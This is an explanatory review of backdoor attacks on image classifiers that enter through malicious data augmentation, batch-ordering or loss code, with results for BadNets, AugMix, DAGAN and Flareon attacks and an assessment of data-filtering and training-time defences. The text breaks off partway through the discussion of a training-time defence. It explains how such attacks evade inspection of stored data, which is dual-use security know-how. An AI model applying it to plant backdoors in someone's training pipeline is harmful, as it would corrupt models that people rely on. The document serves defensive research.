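# Do backdoor defences work when the data augmentation code is the attacker?

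## Backdoors, training pipelines and how a defence is scored

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine learning model acquires in training and shows only when its input contains a particular change, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs about as well as one without a backdoor, but it assigns photographs containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Research on backdoors began growing quickly in 2017. Much of it concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) still describes this as the most commonly studied route.

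Training an image model takes a lot of software, and the model's owner has usually written little of it. An attacker who controls the right piece of it can plant a backdoor without changing any stored files. One such piece is the data augmentation code, which makes random changes to training images as they load. Researchers have tested most defences against poisoned datasets, which leaves open how well they work when the poison comes from the augmentation code.

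### From image file to weight update

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a mid-sized network on it in the ordinary way for *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, and the network classified 93.65% of the test pictures correctly.

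A training picture of a cat starts as a file on disk with the label "cat". During training, a loading routine reads the file into memory, and the augmentation code may randomly mirror the copy in memory, shift it by a few pixels, rotate it or alter its colours. The picture still shows a cat, so the label stays the same, and the variety helps the model classify pictures it wasn't trained on. A sampler then groups the cat with other pictures into a batch of, say, 128.

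The network gives each picture in the batch a probability for each of the ten classes. A loss function compares those probabilities with the labels and returns a number, which is large when the network gave the correct label little probability. The training code averages this over the batch, L = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₁₂₈)/128, and works out the gradient ∇L, which records how L would change with each of the network's weights θ. It then moves the weights a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

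θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

With batches of 128, one pass through the dataset (an epoch) takes 391 such updates. Training runs for many epochs, and the augmentation code draws new random changes in each one.

An attacker can act at almost any of these steps. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the pipeline through to the hardware that runs the finished model, and marks 24 places where someone could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The insertion route is the place where the attacker acts.

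The most obvious way to plant a backdoor is to alter the stored data. An attacker with write access changes some files, and the changes persist, so anyone who opens the folder might find them.

Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, planted backdoors using only a malicious augmentation routine, leaving the dataset on disk clean. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, describe such changes as transient, because the routine alters a picture just before training uses it and never saves the result. They add that engineers rarely keep or review augmented pictures, since this would mean storing a new copy of the dataset for every epoch. The attacker, they argue, therefore has no need to be subtle. The storage argument depends on the size of the dataset. For CIFAR-10, 300 epochs produce 15 million pictures of about 3 kilobytes each, or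 46 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The argument is far stronger for millions of full-size photographs.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to plant a backdoor through batching alone, without altering any picture or label. The attack code searches the genuine training pictures for batches whose gradient is close to the one poisoned pictures would produce, then feeds those batches to the model. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time (give or take 13 points) when the attacker could compute the model's loss and 68% (give or take 19) when the attacker could not, compared with 99% when the pictures were altered. The batching attack is weaker and much less predictable, but inspecting individual pictures will not reveal it.

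An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the loss code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, wrote a loss function that makes triggered copies of the pictures in each batch and computes a second loss for classifying those copies as the target class. It returns a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this backdoor loss. The rest of the training program runs as before, and the attacker never sees the data or the resulting model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also examined the test suites of three popular code repositories and found tests that checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

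Finally, an attacker can wait until training is over and edit the weights, or tamper with the compiler that turns the model into machine code. Clifford and colleagues attacked through the compiler and concluded that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. Their backdoor is an unusually favourable case for that conclusion because it leaves no trace in the data or the weights. A backdoor from augmentation code must change the weights, so the trained model contains evidence that a defender could find, even though the stored dataset contains none.

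### BadNets, the simple case

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field its standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They first used handwritten digits, and their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. They had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so the backdoor would not be set off by accident. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, and labelled the copies with the output they wanted from the model. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network.

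Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single-pixel trigger, and the network learned both tasks. Its error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained without the backdoor, and in some cases was slightly lower. It failed to return the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A bright corner pixel that always comes with the same label is an easy pattern to learn, and some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond almost only to the trigger.

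They repeated the exercise with photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored model classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on clean pictures would have no reason to reject it. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

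The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. The digit attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and later researchers have used much lower rates. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the usual rates are 1% and 5%, which for CIFAR-10 means 500 or 2,500 pictures. When the poison comes from augmentation code, the rate in a single epoch can be far lower than the share of the dataset poisoned over the whole training run. If the code adds the trigger to each picture with a probability of 1% and draws again in every epoch, only about 500 pictures carry the trigger in each epoch, but about 95% of the dataset will have carried it at least once after 300 epochs.

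BadNets is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 example, the training set would contain cats with a patch in the corner and the label "truck", which a person looking through the pictures could spot. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. For instance, the attacker may put the trigger only on real trucks, but then has to get the model to rely on the trigger when the truck alone is enough to predict the label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution, which is to distort the poisoned pictures or generate them artificially while keeping their labels plausible. The batch-reordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues is also clean-label, and it doesn't alter the pictures.

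### Where defences act and how to score them

Wu and colleagues sort defences by the point at which they act.

- Before training, the defender searches the dataset for poisoned examples and removes them.
- During training, the defender changes the training procedure so that the model does not take up the backdoor even if the data contains poison.
- After training, the defender checks the finished model for a backdoor or adjusts its weights to remove one.
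- At inference, when the model is in use, the defender screens incoming pictures and rejects or cleans those that seem to carry a trigger.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training and 33% during it. Defences that act before training are rare. (They have no separate class for inference, and count at least some of the defences that screen incoming pictures as post-training.)

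Almost every comparison uses two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, none of them from the target class. If the backdoored model assigns 940 of them to the target class, the attack success rate is 94%. If the tester then applies a defence and the model assigns only 60 of the same pictures to the target class, the rate falls to 6%.

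The 6% doesn't show how the model labelled the other 940 pictures. The repaired model might label 700 of the 1,000 correctly and put 240 in other wrong classes. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures assigned their original class, which here would be 70%. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much the defence harms the model's performance on clean pictures. A model that labels every picture a frog is useless, but its attack success rate is zero unless the attacker chose frogs as the target. If clean accuracy in the example fell from 94% to 92%, the loss was modest. Wu and colleagues combine the changes in attack success and clean accuracy in a single score, the defence effectiveness rate. It adds 1 to the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy and halves the result: (0.88 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.93. A defence that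 does nothing gets 0.5, so 0.93 is less impressive than it would be on a scale where doing nothing scored zero.

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences and found that several produced useless models of this kind, with clean accuracy close to zero on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million photographs. Yet the papers they reviewed report clean accuracy for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. They report attack success rate for 65% and 80%, respectively.

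A low attack success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Rance and colleagues measured a rate of 10.08% on a CIFAR-10 model trained without any poison, presumably because a tenth of the test pictures belonged to the target class. Testers can remove this effect by leaving those pictures out, as in the example above. But if the trigger is a heavy blur or a rotation, a clean model will also misread some of the altered pictures and assign some of them to the target class. The safest comparison is with a model trained using the same recipe but without the poison.

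Defences that only raise an alarm need different scores. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean items flagged by mistake. On a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned pictures, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 450 poisoned pictures and 2,475 clean ones, and would miss the other 50 poisoned pictures. Some detectors check whole models instead, and these tend to be tested on small samples. Abad and colleagues tried three model detectors on ten poisoned models, so each model changed the detection rate by ten percentage points.

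### Trigger form and insertion route

A trigger's form is separate from how the attacker gets it into training. A trigger may be a patch, a faint pattern over the whole picture, a natural object such as a pair of glasses, or a transformation of the whole picture, such as rotation, blur or slight warping. The attacker could introduce most of these through the stored data, the augmentation code or the loss code.

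| | Poison in the stored dataset | Poison from code that runs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Added patch or pattern | The corner pixel of Gu and colleagues | The loss code of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov |
| Transformation | Rotated and relabelled copies saved to disk | The rotation and blur attacks of Rance and colleagues |

The literature often conflates the two. Abbasi and colleagues give them separate headings and call such dimensions "often orthogonal", but they list only three insertion stages: the dataset, the model's parameters and the moment of inference. Malicious training code has no separate entry, although *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) had already treated code poisoning as a distinct type of attack. This affects how WaNet, a 2021 attack whose trigger is a barely visible warp of the picture, is classified. Abbasi and colleagues discuss it under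 dataset poisoning, while Wu and colleagues class it among attacks whose author controls the training process. If a defence does badly against WaNet, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the warp or the attacker's control of training is responsible.

The simplest augmentation attack, in which the code rotates or blurs some pictures and relabels them, differs from BadNets in both the trigger and the route by which the poison gets in. Rance and colleagues also built two versions that keep an added pattern as the trigger and change only the route. Either difference can make a defence fail. A program that scans the stored files before training will miss poison that the augmentation code adds later, even if the trigger is the plain corner patch of 2017. A program that searches the finished model for a small patch does not depend on how the poison got in, but it may well miss a rotation,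 even if the attacker saved the rotated pictures openly to disk. A fair test therefore has to vary only one of the two at a time. Most tests of rotation or warping triggers give the defence a ready-made dataset or a finished model. They can show whether the defence works against the trigger, but not whether it would have had the poisoned pictures to inspect in an augmentation attack.

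## How malicious augmentation plants a backdoor

### Choosing which clean pictures go together

Shumailov and colleagues' batch-order attack came a year before the augmentation attacks, one of which uses the same method. The method works because the pictures in a batch affect the weights only through their average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient change the model the same way, whatever the pictures show.

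Take a toy model with two weights, and suppose that a batch of triggered and relabelled pictures would produce the gradient (0.4, −0.2). Three untouched pictures with gradients (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.2, 0.4) average to exactly that. If the attack code finds those three in the dataset and feeds them to the model together, the model takes the same step as it would have taken on the poisoned batch. A real network has millions of weights, so the code has to settle for an approximate match. Given a poisoned batch X̂, it looks for the genuine batch X that makes this distance as small as possible:

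‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖

Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and kept the one whose average gradient was closest to the target. They also worked out when the search must fail. If every genuine gradient had the form (x, 2x), for instance, every average would too, so no choice of pictures could produce (1, 1). If the gradients vary in all directions, a longer search gets closer, and a bigger dataset gives the attacker more to choose from.

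The attack code needs gradients to compare. If it can't access the model, it trains a second one, called a surrogate, on the same batches and uses the surrogate's gradients instead. The code could be in the sampler or the routine that fetches data in advance. It could also be in the operating system, the disk or the storage manager of a computing cluster, none of which an engineer reviewing the training program would normally inspect.

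In the main experiment, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then received ten chosen batches. The success rates of 91% and 68% given earlier are the best of three batch sizes. Without access to the model, the attack worked only 56% of the time with batches of 32 and 49% with batches of 64. Those figures are also for a favourable trigger, a flag-like pattern across the whole picture. When Shumailov and colleagues instead used nine white lines at the top of the picture, success fell to 22–34% with access to the model and 16–18% without it, compared with about 10% for a model trained normally. Clean accuracy rose or fell by no more than about two points. They attribute this to the chosen batches still consisting of real, correctly labelled pictures, from which the model keeps learning the ordinary task.

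### A rotation and a changed label

The simplest attack by Rance and colleagues implements BadNets in the augmentation code. For each picture in a batch, the code makes a random draw, as legitimate augmentation code also does. Depending on the draw, it either leaves the picture unchanged or applies a fixed transformation, such as a 45° clockwise rotation, and labels the picture class 0. The model learns the ten classes from the unchanged pictures and learns from the others to associate the rotation with class 0. The attacker can then rotate a picture by the same angle to make the trained model classify it as class 0.

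The augmentation routine needs to change labels but doesn't need access to the model. Many augmentation functions receive only the image, so they can't change labels, but Rance and colleagues say programmers usually implement augmentation as a wrapper around the whole dataset, which gives the code access to the labels too.

They tried six triggers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All figures are percentages.

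| Trigger | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 94.43 | 10.08 | 78.13 | 2.33 |
| Rotation by 45° | 94.66 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Colour inversion | 94.05 | 98.96 | 77.54 | 95.91 |
| Vertical flip | 92.46 | 98.73 | 74.97 | 91.94 |
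| CutMix with a class 0 picture | 94.43 | 99.34 | 77.44 | 99.33 |
| CutMix with another class | 94.56 | 99.48 | 77.49 | 99.23 |

The rotation model scored 0.23 points above the baseline on clean CIFAR-10 images. The results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so this difference is best read as no change.

The vertical flip was the least effective trigger and reduced clean accuracy the most. Rance and colleagues think this is because the flip is harder for the network to detect. Rotation may be unusually easy to detect, because turning a square picture by 45° leaves four empty corners. Unless the code fills them with something natural, the network can learn to recognise the corners instead of the rotation itself. A defender who searched the model for a small patch might then be more successful than expected against a rotation trigger.

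CutMix is a standard augmentation method that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and blends their labels in proportion. Because ordinary CutMix also changes labels, an altered label is less suspicious after CutMix than after a rotation. CutMix was a weaker trigger on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, where it worked 81–84% of the time.

Earlier work had suggested that strong data augmentation protects against BadNets. Rance and colleagues expect it to help less here, since a transformation that runs after the malicious one will not undo it. They did not test this, and augmentation might still help. If the victim's own code also rotated pictures by random angles and kept their labels, the model would see tilted cats labelled "cat" as well as tilted cats labelled as class 0, which ought to weaken the backdoor. The ordinary augmentation in their experiments only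 mirrored pictures and shifted them slightly, so it did not produce correctly labelled rotated pictures that would counteract the malicious ones.

### A generator with the backdoor in its weights

Anyone can catch the rotation attack by comparing the augmented pictures with their labels, or by reading the code and finding the line that sets the label. The generator attack has no such line. It uses DAGAN, an augmentation method built on a generative adversarial network. DAGAN takes a real picture and some random numbers and generates a new picture, which should belong to the same class. The classifier then trains on the new picture with the old picture's label.

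Rance and colleagues trained a DAGAN on MNIST that treats the digit 1 differently from the rest. Given a 1, it sometimes generates another 1 and sometimes generates a 0 with a trigger pattern on it. The classifier trains on both with the label "1", because the input was a 1. It learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1.

They call this a clean-label attack because no code edits a label. The term fits only loosely, since the picture that reaches the classifier shows a 0 and is labelled "1". A person checking the generator's output would find the same kind of mismatch as in BadNets. The attacker's main advantage is that the backdoor is hard to find in the code. A reviewer would see an ordinary generator and a file of weights, and would learn nothing from reading the weights.

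The attack greatly reduces clean accuracy. In the table, p is the share of the target class's training examples for which the generator learns to draw the trigger, and all other figures are percentages. Omniglot is a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Rance and colleagues cut it down to 50 classes with 15 training pictures each.

| p | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | Omniglot clean accuracy | Omniglot attack success |
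|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 | 0.00 | 84.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 75.91 | 38.60 | 53.10 | 73.33 |
| 0.5 | 83.30 | 99.65 | 29.66 | 53.33 |
| 0.75 | 60.33 | 85.12 | 26.21 | 100.00 |

On MNIST, the even split did best on both scores. Rance and colleagues suspect that at 0.25 and 0.75 the generator learned to never or always draw the trigger, so the remaining quarter of its examples only disrupted its training. The Omniglot results follow no clear pattern. All three Omniglot attack success rates are multiples of 1/15, which is consistent with a test on as few as 15 pictures.

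A classifier that gets 83% on MNIST would alarm anyone who knew the dataset, since simple networks get 99%. But the backdoor may not have caused the whole loss. The no-attack score is the same 99.25% as in the rotation experiments, so it apparently comes from a classifier trained without DAGAN. The table doesn't include a classifier trained with a DAGAN that plants no backdoor, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the backdoor and how much from a mediocre generator.

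Later attacks on generated training data do much better. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. Clean-label attacks are usually difficult because the object itself already predicts the label, which leaves a classifier little to gain from learning the trigger. To measure this difficulty, they added a trigger to target-class pictures and recorded the probability that a clean model still gave the correct class. A higher probability means a harder attack. With an existing attack, it was 0.33 for natural photographs in a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 0.45 for generated ones. The success rate of COMBAT, an earlier clean-label attack that alters pixels directly, fell from 41% on natural pictures to 15% on generated ones. On a dataset of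 pet photographs, though, the measure rose only from 0.29 to 0.30 and COMBAT still fell from 18% to 4%, so the measure cannot fully explain the drop.

Their own attack leaves the pixels alone and alters z, the diffusion model's internal representation of the picture, partway through generation:

z′ = (1 + w)z + b

Here w and b are fixed numbers that the attacker learns in advance using a surrogate classifier. The remaining generation steps blend the change into a natural-looking picture. Xiang and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the target class's training pictures in six small datasets. The attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average, ranging from 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98% on a cut-down CIFAR-10 with 100 pictures per class. Accuracy on clean pictures changed by an average of 0.03 percentage points. The researchers also told 20 people what triggers typically look like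 and asked them to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% expected from guessing.

Xiang and colleagues generate the pictures and add them to the training set before training begins. A defence that scans the dataset would therefore check the poisoned pictures, which it would miss if the generator made new ones in each epoch. Even so, having the poisoned pictures available to the defence may not be enough to stop the attack. When they cleaned the training pictures with DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove triggers, attack success on the small CIFAR-10 set fell only from 98% to 78%.

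An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without modifying the victim's software. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) considers publicly released diffusion models as a route for backdoors into classifiers trained on their output. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* describes how one infected model can spread a backdoor to many classifiers.

### Tuning the random numbers in AugMix

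AugMix, a widely used augmentation method, puts a picture through several chains of simple transformations, blends the results using random weights and then mixes the blend with the original. Rance and colleagues replaced the random weights with ones chosen to make the gradient of the augmented batch resemble that of a batch with an obvious trigger and false labels.

The AugMix attack solves the same matching problem as the batch-order attack of Shumailov and colleagues, but it searches over mixing weights. The batch-order attack can only try combinations of existing pictures and keep the best. Because mixing weights are continuous, the AugMix routine can calculate how to adjust each one to bring the two gradients closer, and it repeats this 200 times per batch. With 20 chains, each picture has 21 adjustable numbers, or 2,688 for a batch of 128. Like the batch-order attack without model access,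 the routine takes its gradients from a surrogate model.

Attack success on CIFAR-10 rose with the batch size, from 84.73% with batches of 32 to 89.88% with 64 and 95.77% with 128. Rance and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of weights to tune. Clean accuracy fell from 83.83% without the attack to 79.10% with batches of 128, and it fell almost as much with the smaller batches.

Rance and colleagues present the 95.77% as an improvement on the 91% of the batch-order attack. That comparison is unreliable because the 91% varied by 13 points either way and came from a different network, with an attacker who could compute the model's loss. The AugMix routine cannot do that. The 68% for an attacker without access to the model is a closer comparison, and the gain over it is large. Some of that gain may come from the surrogate, which was given the same architecture as the victim's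 model. A real attacker might have to guess the architecture.

Clean accuracy without the attack is about 84%, ten points below that of the fully trained model in the rotation experiments, because each network was trained for only ten clean epochs. Ten malicious batches were then applied and the result was measured. The experiment shows that a few batches can plant the backdoor, but not whether it would survive a few hundred more epochs of honest training. An attacker might have to keep renewing it.

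This attack's output is the hardest of the three for a defender to fault, because the labels are correct and unmodified AugMix could have produced every image by chance. But the attack is slow. Ten batches with 200 rounds of adjustment each require at least 2,000 gradient calculations, whereas a whole epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes 391. The routine must also train its surrogate. Rance and colleagues concede that the delay is noticeable and that a careful reader of the source code would find the attack. They suggest that an augmentation method with a genuine optimisation step, such as AutoAugment, would hide the attack better.

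### Flareon and a warp for every class

*Flareon* (2022; journal version December 2025) describes an attack with correct labels, plausible pictures and no surrogate. The malicious routine gives each class its own slight warp, a fixed pattern of small displacements that bends the picture. In every batch, it warps 80% of the pictures, giving each one the warp of its true class. The routine doesn't change the labels or, unlike the loss-code attack, the loss function. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model, data or training settings in advance.

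After this treatment, the animal and the warp both predict the label "cat", and they always appear together during training. To use the backdoor, the attacker applies the cat warp to a picture of a truck, and the model usually classifies the result as a cat. Since every class has its own warp, the attacker can choose any class as the target each time they use the backdoor, whereas the rotation attack fixes its target during training.

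*Flareon* attributes the backdoor to shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to rely on whichever simple feature predicts the label. Cats vary in pose and colour, but the warp applied to cat pictures is always the same, so it is the simpler feature. The 20% of pictures without a warp presumably keep the model learning about cats as well, since it can't use the warp to classify those.

Flareon's augmentation routine alters about 102 pictures in each batch of 128, selects a new set each epoch and saves none of the altered pictures. An attacker would have to alter 40,000 of the 50,000 files in a stored copy of CIFAR-10 to reach the same poisoning rate. Most clean-label attacks poison only a few pictures from one class, so each one needs a strong effect on the model. Flareon can use a mild trigger because the trigger appears in most of the training pictures.

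The parameter β controls the strength of the warp. In the paper's comparison of warp strengths on CIFAR-10, β = 2 gives 94.43% clean accuracy and 97.88% attack success. A separate table, which tests how much the attack depends on ordinary augmentation, gives 95.35% clean accuracy and 94.12% attack success for what looks like much the same setting. The first pair is the better one to quote as the attack's main result, but the gap between the tables suggests that differences of three or four points are weak evidence.

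Removing ordinary augmentation has a far larger effect than that. In the second table, clean accuracy drops from 95.35% to 78.23% and attack success from 94.12% to 65.91%. The clean baseline is 92.26%. Shortcut learning easily explains the first drop, because a model that relies on warps will struggle with test pictures that have none. It explains the second less well, since a model that relied more on warps should be easier to attack. Memorisation might explain both. A network that sees too little variety can learn its training pictures individually, and then it relies less on either the animal or the warp.

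These figures shouldn't reassure defenders much, because victims run the malicious routine to get augmentation, so it will normally mirror and shift the pictures too. But the figures do show that the attack is affected by the victim's training recipe, even though the attacker doesn't need to know it. Testing Flareon without the usual augmentation would make the attack look weaker and easier to notice than it is in practice.

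### What each attack leaves visible

Rance and colleagues presented their attacks at a 2023 workshop on backdoor attacks and defences. They tested no defence, so their remarks on how hard the attacks are to detect are predictions based on how the attacks work. *Flareon* includes tests against defences, which appear below with other direct tests.

The table compares the traces of the batch-order attack and the four augmentation attacks that leave the stored dataset clean. The running-time entries for the rotation, generator and Flareon attacks are estimates based on the amount of computation. The accuracy losses are mostly for CIFAR-10. A defender will notice a loss only if they know what the model should have scored, which is easy to find out for a standard dataset but much harder for a company's own data, where a four-point loss could be mistaken for ordinary poor performance.

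| | Batch order | Rotation or other simple transformation | Generator (DAGAN) | AugMix | Flareon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Labels after augmentation | Correct | Changed to the target class | Unchanged, but wrong for the pictures with triggers | Correct | Correct |
| Plausibility of the pictures | Genuine pictures in an unusual selection | Plausible one at a time, but the same transformation keeps recurring | Poor: a 0 with a pattern on it, labelled "1" | Within AugMix's normal range | Slightly warped, with the same warp throughout a class |
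| Source code | A search for batches and perhaps a surrogate, possibly outside the training program | A line that changes the label | Looks normal, because the behaviour is in the weights | An optimisation loop and a surrogate | A small change that makes the warp depend on the label |
| Running time | Longer, because of the search | Probably almost unchanged | Probably the same as for an honest generator | Noticeably longer | Probably a little longer |
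| Loss of clean accuracy | None clearly measurable | 0–2 points, or up to 3 on CIFAR-100 | 16 points on MNIST and 54 on Omniglot at p = 0.5 | 4–5 points | Little sign of any with ordinary augmentation, 14 points without it |

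## What each kind of defence assumes, and what that predicts

Whether a defence should work against an augmentation attack depends on what it assumes about the trigger and how the backdoor is inserted. Most defence papers state a threat model, meaning what the attacker can and can't do, and the method usually needs further conditions to work. The verdicts below are predictions made by comparing attacks with these assumptions, and researchers have tested only a few of them directly.

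### Filtering the stored data

The oldest defences look for poisoned files. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin by training a network on the suspect dataset. For every picture they take the output of a late layer, a list of numbers R(x) called the picture's representation. Within each class they subtract the average representation R̄ and find the direction v along which the pictures vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

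score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned pictures a class could contain, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the list, and retrains from scratch. This works because the trigger predicts the label so well that training amplifies it, which separates poisoned pictures from clean ones in the representation. Tran and colleagues also tried the calculation on raw pixels and found the signal too weak.

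They prove a condition under which the scores reliably separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, which has to be below one half. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned pictures, and let σ² limit how much either group varies in any direction. The scores separate the groups if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With 5% poison, a gap of about 11σ between the averages is sufficient for the method to work, and with 1% poison, a gap of about 24σ is. The method can also work with smaller gaps. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of pictures containing the trigger, and filtering often removed all 250.

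Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train on the suspect data first. They record the activations of the last hidden layer, reduce their dimensions and split each class into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the defender compares their sizes. In a clean class they are roughly equal, while in a poisoned class nearly all the poison lands in its own cluster, so an unusually small cluster is suspicious. To check it, the defender can retrain without that cluster and have the new model classify it. If the model classifies most of a cluster labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster is poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the clusters separate badly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

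Both methods assume an attacker who alters the data but does not interfere with training. In an augmentation attack, the stored files contain no poisoned group for them to separate out. Spectral Signatures would still delete pictures. If the defender allowed for 250 poisoned pictures per class, it would remove 375 from each class, or 3,750 clean pictures in total, and the defender would then retrain using the malicious code.

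*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) instead aims to find a small set of pictures that is certainly clean, for use in other defences. Meta-Sift adjusts a weight on each picture to divide the dataset in two, so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned pictures differ from clean ones in a systematic way, so the worst division tends to separate the two. The method repeats this on randomly perturbed copies and combines the results. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it picked out entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. Under an augmentation attack, any set it picked would be clean, because every stored file is clean. The set would still be dangerous to anyone who loaded it through the malicious routine.

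Newer work can rest on the same assumption. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. It still flags examples whose representations lie unusually far along the main direction of variation. If the examples were clean on disk and the training app's augmentation code were malicious, that step should miss the attack for the same reason.

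### Why there is no poisoned subset to find

A defender who suspected the augmentation code might try to work out which files it had altered. For the rotation attack, the answer is all of them, because the code draws again in every epoch. If it alters a picture with probability 0.1 in each epoch, then over 300 epochs it alters the average picture 0.1 × 300 = 30 times. The chance that it never alters a particular picture is

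0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about 2 in 10¹⁴. Even among all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the chance that a single one escapes is about one in a billion. Nor does any picture get much more than its share, since the number of alterations has a standard deviation of only about 5. Removing some of the files therefore leaves the attack as strong as before. (Rance and colleagues did train for 300 epochs, but they don't state the probability they used for rotation, so 0.1 is only an illustration.)

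The calculation doesn't apply to the AugMix attack, which needed only ten malicious batches of 128 pictures each. That is at most 1,280 pictures, under 3% of the dataset. But those pictures have correct labels and no trigger, so a filter would detect nothing wrong with them.

Among the copies in memory, the rotated pictures do form a distinct group. A defender could save one epoch of augmented pictures and run a filter on those, but rotated pictures may outnumber upright ones in the target class. Suppose the target is class 0 and p = 0.1. Class 0 starts with 5,000 pictures, of which the code rotates 500, and it gains 4,500 rotated pictures from the other nine classes. It now has 5,000 rotated pictures and 4,500 upright ones. Tran and colleagues' condition fails because the poison is the majority, and a rule that discards the smaller cluster would discard the clean pictures. Filters could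 well work on saved copies when p is below 1/11, or about 9%, because the rotated pictures are then the minority. Above that, the defender hardly needs a filter, since counting the labels would reveal the imbalance. At p = 0.1, class 0 would have 9,500 pictures and each of the others 4,500.

That count would look normal under Flareon, which doesn't change labels. With 80% of every class warped, a filter that removed the smaller group would remove the clean pictures.

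This attacker can also raise the poisoning rate with no extra effort. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) searches for training settings that increase the share of poisoned data needed to backdoor a model, and achieves a three- to fivefold increase. That helps against someone who has to create accounts or take over devices to contribute more data. The paper excludes attacks on the software supply chain, where an attacker can raise the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% by changing one number in the code.

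### Isolating poison during training

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, start from the observation that networks learn backdoors quickly. They tried nine attacks, and in six of them the loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two epochs. Their method, ABL, first exaggerates the difference. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up, but poisoned examples are so easy that they tend to slip below the line anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, the model minimises

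L = (average loss on the remaining examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes the model unlearn whatever the isolated examples taught it. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data can defeat an attack that poisons half of it, because all the poisoned examples share a trigger and a target class.

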